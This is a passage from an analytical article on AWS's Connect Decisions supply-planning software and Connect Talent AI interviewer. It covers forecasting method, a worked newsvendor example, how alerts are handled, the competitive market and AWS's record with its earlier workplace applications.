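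AWS has not explained how it weights the models. A common method is the back-test. The software hides the last eight weeks of sales from the models, has each one forecast them, and gives more weight to those that came closest. If a model with a weight of 75% forecasts sales of 100 sofas and one with 25% forecasts 140, the ensemble forecasts 110. AWS lets customers see how accurate its models were in back-tests.

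The software bases its forecast for a new product on sales of similar products, earlier launches and regional demand. It can also use public information such as weather, holidays and sporting events, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Decisions*. The agents ask planners about upcoming promotions and combine the forecast with estimates from sales, marketing and finance into one plan.

### How cautious a forecast should be

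A forecast for a new product gives a range of possible demand, and the planner has to choose a quantity from that range to order. Planners usually choose the P50, the quantity that demand has a 50% chance of exceeding. If they order the P30 quantity, demand has a 70% chance of exceeding the order.

In an example AWS showed in Beijing, a planner asks for a more conservative approach to new products. The agent offers to use the P30 instead of the P50 for the first six weeks of every launch, and estimates that this will save $85,000 in excess stock in the first quarter.

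That figure leaves out the sales lost by ordering less. Suppose the furniture shop launches a lamp and expects to sell 1,000 in six weeks, with a standard deviation of 300. Demand follows a bell curve, and the shop can't reorder in time. The last two columns give the average combined cost of leftovers and lost sales for two different lamps.

| Order | Lamps ordered | Average left over | Average sales lost | Cost if a leftover loses $21 and a missed sale $9 | Cost if a leftover loses $10 and a missed sale $20 |
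|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| P30 | 843 | 57 | 214 | $3,100 | $4,900 |

The cautious order halves the leftovers in either case. It saves the shop about $500 on a lamp that loses a lot of money if it goes unsold, but costs it about $1,300 on a lamp with a good profit margin.

The newsvendor rule, from operations research, finds the best point in the range by dividing the cost of a missed sale by the sum of that cost and the cost of a leftover. For the first lamp, 9 ÷ (9 + 21) gives 0.30, so the P30 is right. For the second, 20 ÷ (20 + 10) gives 0.67, so the shop should order more than the P50. Using the same point in the range for all new products, as in AWS's example, would be wrong for many of them. The software could calculate a separate figure for each product if the company supplies the costs. A planner should ask to see the lost sales as well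 as the savings.

### From an alert to a decision

The supply-planning agent turns the forecast into orders that fit factory capacity, storage space and suppliers' delivery times. From then on, the software compares the plan with what happens and raises an exception when they differ by too much.

Large companies get thousands of these alerts, and many have the same cause. If one container is stuck in a port, every product inside it may trigger its own alert, though the planner has only one decision to make. Connect Decisions groups alerts that call for the same action and ranks them by the company's priorities, so the planner sees only a few.

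The root-cause agent then looks for an explanation. A shortage of sofas might come from a late supplier, a promotion that sold better than expected or a forecast that was too low, and each calls for a different response. The recommendation agent proposes several responses, each with a projected effect, a cost and a confidence score. For the late container, the shop might pay for faster transport, buy from another supplier or ask customers to wait. The confidence scores are useful only if options scored at 80% succeed about 80% of the time, and AWS does not appear to have published figures on that.

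The planner picks an option and explains why. The software stores the reason and applies it to similar cases. Ozgur Dogan, the AWS vice president in charge, told Supply Chain Dive that this "spreads [it] to everyone". This is useful when an experienced planner knows that a certain supplier always recovers within a week. It can do harm when the reason applied only once, for example because an important customer was visiting the factory. According to 李, AWS expects customers to approve every action at first and later let the agents carry out standard, low-risk ones on their own.

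Software can learn from people's choices more safely in stock planning than in hiring, because the results come back quickly. A planner who overrules a forecast finds out within weeks whether the shelves were empty. This feedback is still incomplete. If a shop orders 843 lamps and sells out, its records show 843 sales even if 1,000 people wanted one, and software that treats sales as demand will order too few again. Employers get much less complete feedback, since they never see how the people they rejected would have done.

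### Who uses Connect Decisions

Dogan said at the launch that more than ten companies had been testing Connect Decisions since late 2025. Amazon named two, the car-parts maker Wells Vehicle Electronics and the Indian motorcycle maker TVS Motor. AWS's product page now also quotes the connector and sensor maker TE Connectivity and the truck accessories company RealTruck.

The quotations contain no measurements. RealTruck says it is "moving toward" a better way of planning, and TE Connectivity praises the product's vision. TVS comes closest to reporting a result, crediting the software with "helping to reduce line stoppages in targeted areas." According to GeekWire, an unnamed early customer uses the software in meetings to test what-if scenarios, and its procurement team has asked to use it too.

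Vinasoy, a Vietnamese soy milk maker, cut its out-of-stock rate by 20% within two months of introducing a generative AI system based on AWS, according to *Vinasoy reports 20% out-of-stock reduction with AWS AI* (Daws, 2026). Vinasoy may have built the system itself with AWS's tools, so the result is not clear evidence for Connect Decisions. It could even support the opposite argument, that companies can build such systems themselves.

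Established vendors are making similar changes. *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* (Wilson, 2026) describes how Blue Yonder, which has sold planning software for decades, is replacing dashboards with AI agents that people supervise.

### Selling what Amazon built for itself

Li initially thought hiring and supply-chain software were markets for companies smaller than AWS, the largest cloud provider. Chen Xiaojian, who heads solutions architecture for AWS in China, answered that Amazon had deep experience in both and was making that experience available through AI. Amazon has had two large successes with this strategy. AWS began as infrastructure for Amazon's shop, according to SiliconANGLE, and Connect began as the software behind Amazon's customer service.

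Connect's customers now include Capital One, Hilton, State Farm and Air Canada, though many people doubted that it could succeed against established call-centre vendors. AWS announced the $1 billion annual rate with its results for the third quarter of 2025.

Amazon's experience was probably only part of the reason. Call-centre vendors usually charged for each employee who used the software, while AWS charged mainly for use. Info-Tech Research Group cites an AWS example in which a centre with 75 staff pays about $4,781 a month, or $64 per person. Info-Tech calls the example extremely conservative, and its staff spend only about 22 hours each per month on the phone. Still, a customer could try Connect cheaply and pay more as its call volume grew. Pricing Connect Talent by use would also suit a retailer that interviews only in October and November.

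AWS's other workplace applications have a much poorer record.

| Application | Purpose | End of service |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycode | Building simple apps without programming | 29 February 2024 |
| WorkDocs | Storing and sharing documents | 25 April 2025 |
| Chime | Online meetings | 20 February 2026 |
| Pinpoint | Running marketing campaigns | 30 October 2026 |
| WorkMail | Email and calendars | 31 March 2027 |

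AWS called closing WorkDocs a "difficult decision", according to Tech Reformers' *Amazon WorkDocs Woes*. AWS's official notices *Amazon Pinpoint end of support* and *Amazon WorkMail end of support* offer no explanation beyond "careful consideration". In March 2026, a month before launching Connect Talent, AWS (2026) announced the end of WorkMail together with that of WorkSpaces Thin Client, a small device for accessing a virtual desktop.

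These failures could be seen as support for the strategy. Every company sends email and holds meetings, so Amazon knew no more about them than Microsoft and Google did, whereas few companies have managed 400 million products. This explanation is plausible, but such patterns are easy to find once the results are known. AWS Supply Chain is harder to explain this way. AWS launched it in 2022, drawing on the same experience, added four capabilities in 2024 and has now replaced it with Connect Decisions. Aubrey nevertheless described April as "day zero" for the applications team. With unusual frankness for a product launch, she told GeekWire that "if we're lucky, we'll have some hits in this collection of four".

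The argument from experience also fits Decisions better than Talent. Amazon runs its warehouses on SCOT's systems every day, but it hires most of its American warehouse workers without an interview. Software built for one organisation can also reflect that organisation's habits. 李 explains that AWS left Connect Health out of its Beijing briefing because the product follows the way clinics work in Europe and America.

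The closures are a practical risk for employers. AWS gave WorkDocs and WorkMail customers about a year to leave, but employers in California must keep interview records for four years.

### The market Connect Talent entered

Josh Bersin told TechTarget that he was surprised to see AWS enter AI interviewing now, because the market was already mature and crowded. Paradox supplies the bots in McDonald's hiring system, McHire, and Sapia.ai developed the one that Starbucks uses. The large HR suites, which combine payroll, staff records and recruiting, offer similar features. Workday, which sells one, bought Paradox in 2025.

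The suites already hold an employer's job applications, so Connect Talent has to be worth the trouble of connecting another product. AWS's existing contracts may help, since many large companies have committed to spending a certain amount with it. Customers can already count their use of OpenAI's coding agent on Bedrock towards these commitments. If AWS did the same for Connect Talent, a company that was behind on its spending could try the interviewer at little extra cost.

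HireVue is the most direct competitor. In March 2026 it bought the technology of Hireguide, a start-up that made AI agents for hiring, and took on its team (HireVue, 2026). On 18 June it launched a voice-based AI Interviewer, which it says is based on more than two decades of hiring science and validation studies (HireVue, 2026). HireVue has published far more than AWS about how it scores answers, but much of that evidence concerns recorded interviews and models trained on human ratings. A buyer should ask whether HireVue has tested the voice interviewer in the same way.

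Smaller companies are also entering the market. Joveo, which sells recruitment advertising, launched an interviewer in March that works on the web, by phone and on WhatsApp, according to HRTech Cube's *Joveo Announced the Launch of AI Interviewer*. Maurer (2026), in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, calls AI interviewers one of the fastest-growing categories in workplace technology. This is consistent with Bersin's account, because text chatbots that screen applicants have existed for about a decade, while voice agents that can hold a conversation are recent. An employer with a chatbot may now be looking for a replacement.

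### Bersin's doubts and the "backdoor"

Bersin thought the technology was probably good but said, "I wonder if it's worth Amazon's time." His main concern was that HR departments want to customise everything, a problem Google and Facebook had already failed to overcome.

In the same article, Pasquale DeMaio argued that recruiters' work is hard, manual and "not very much fun", and that Amazon had developed the science to speed it up. These are reasons employers might want an AI interviewer, more than reasons to buy Amazon's. The editable questions and rubrics address part of Bersin's concern. The rest depends on how many exceptions, approvals and local rules a large employer wants to add, and whether AWS is willing to support them.

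Even if Talent grew as large as Connect was in late 2025, it would bring in only about 0.6% of AWS's revenue. DeMaio gave SiliconANGLE another reason for selling it. He believes Talent will be a "backdoor" to Connect's customer-service products, even though employers can buy it alone. A retailer's HR department would never shop for call-centre software, but once it uses Talent, AWS has a contract with the retailer and knows someone who works there. Fisher (2026), in *Amazon Connect Is Now Amazon Connect Customer*, also sees AWS selling in the opposite direction, using the trust it has earned in call centres to enter new markets.

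Talent can lead employers to sign call-centre contracts with AWS, which gives AWS a reason to keep it cheap. That is good for employers, but AWS may also judge the product partly by how many contracts follow, while employers care about whether it picks the right people.

One of the two products could also reduce demand for the other. According to Fisher, Amazon argued in 2026 that AI could already handle 60–70% of contact-centre calls. If companies use AI for those calls, they will need fewer of the call-centre workers whom Talent is meant to interview. AWS would earn money either way, but a contact centre considering a long contract for Talent should first estimate how many people it will still be hiring in two years.

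### The months before re:Invent

Connect Customer got most of the new features that AWS announced for the family in the second half of 2026. The August issue of AWS's *Amazon Connect Family Monthly Newsletter* (2026) opens with a list of 14 launches, all for Connect Customer or Amazon's bulk email service. Talent was still in preview then, but Decisions had been on sale for more than three months. In September, AWS made its no-code tool for designing customer-service agents generally available in nine regions, including Frankfurt and London.

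On 30 November, the day before its annual re:Invent conference in Las Vegas, AWS added more features to Connect Customer. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, describes one that uses past purchases and current website activity to guess why a customer is calling. AWS says it is more than 90% accurate. Another lets an AI agent fully resolve a problem, including issuing a refund, and brings in a person only when the amount exceeds the company's limit or the case needs judgment.

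On the same day, Thakkar (2026) announced in *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* that Quick was coming to HP computers and gaining shared documents and connections to industry-specific systems. The shared documents return AWS to a market it left 19 months earlier when it closed WorkDocs, this time with an AI agent working in the file.

AWS does not appear to have published revenue or customer numbers for Talent or Decisions. The latest figure for Connect seems to be the same $1 billion, which CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* repeats from the results for the last quarter of 2025. AWS as a whole kept growing. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) calls it a $184 billion business, up from an annual rate of $169 billion in the summer.

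At the conference, a new AI model called Ergo got most of the attention. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, thinks the other launches showed that AWS wants to govern the work that companies give to AI agents as well as supply the computing. The Connect products fit that reading, since each takes over a process that AWS's customers used to run themselves.

Julia White, AWS's chief marketing officer, told reporters that customers who had put AI agents into their existing processes were "actually not getting really better results" (Millward, 2026, *AWS re:Invent 2026*). She advised customers to start from scratch. In April, Amazon had promoted the Connect products as fitting into the way teams already work. Connect Talent automates a familiar step, the screening interview.
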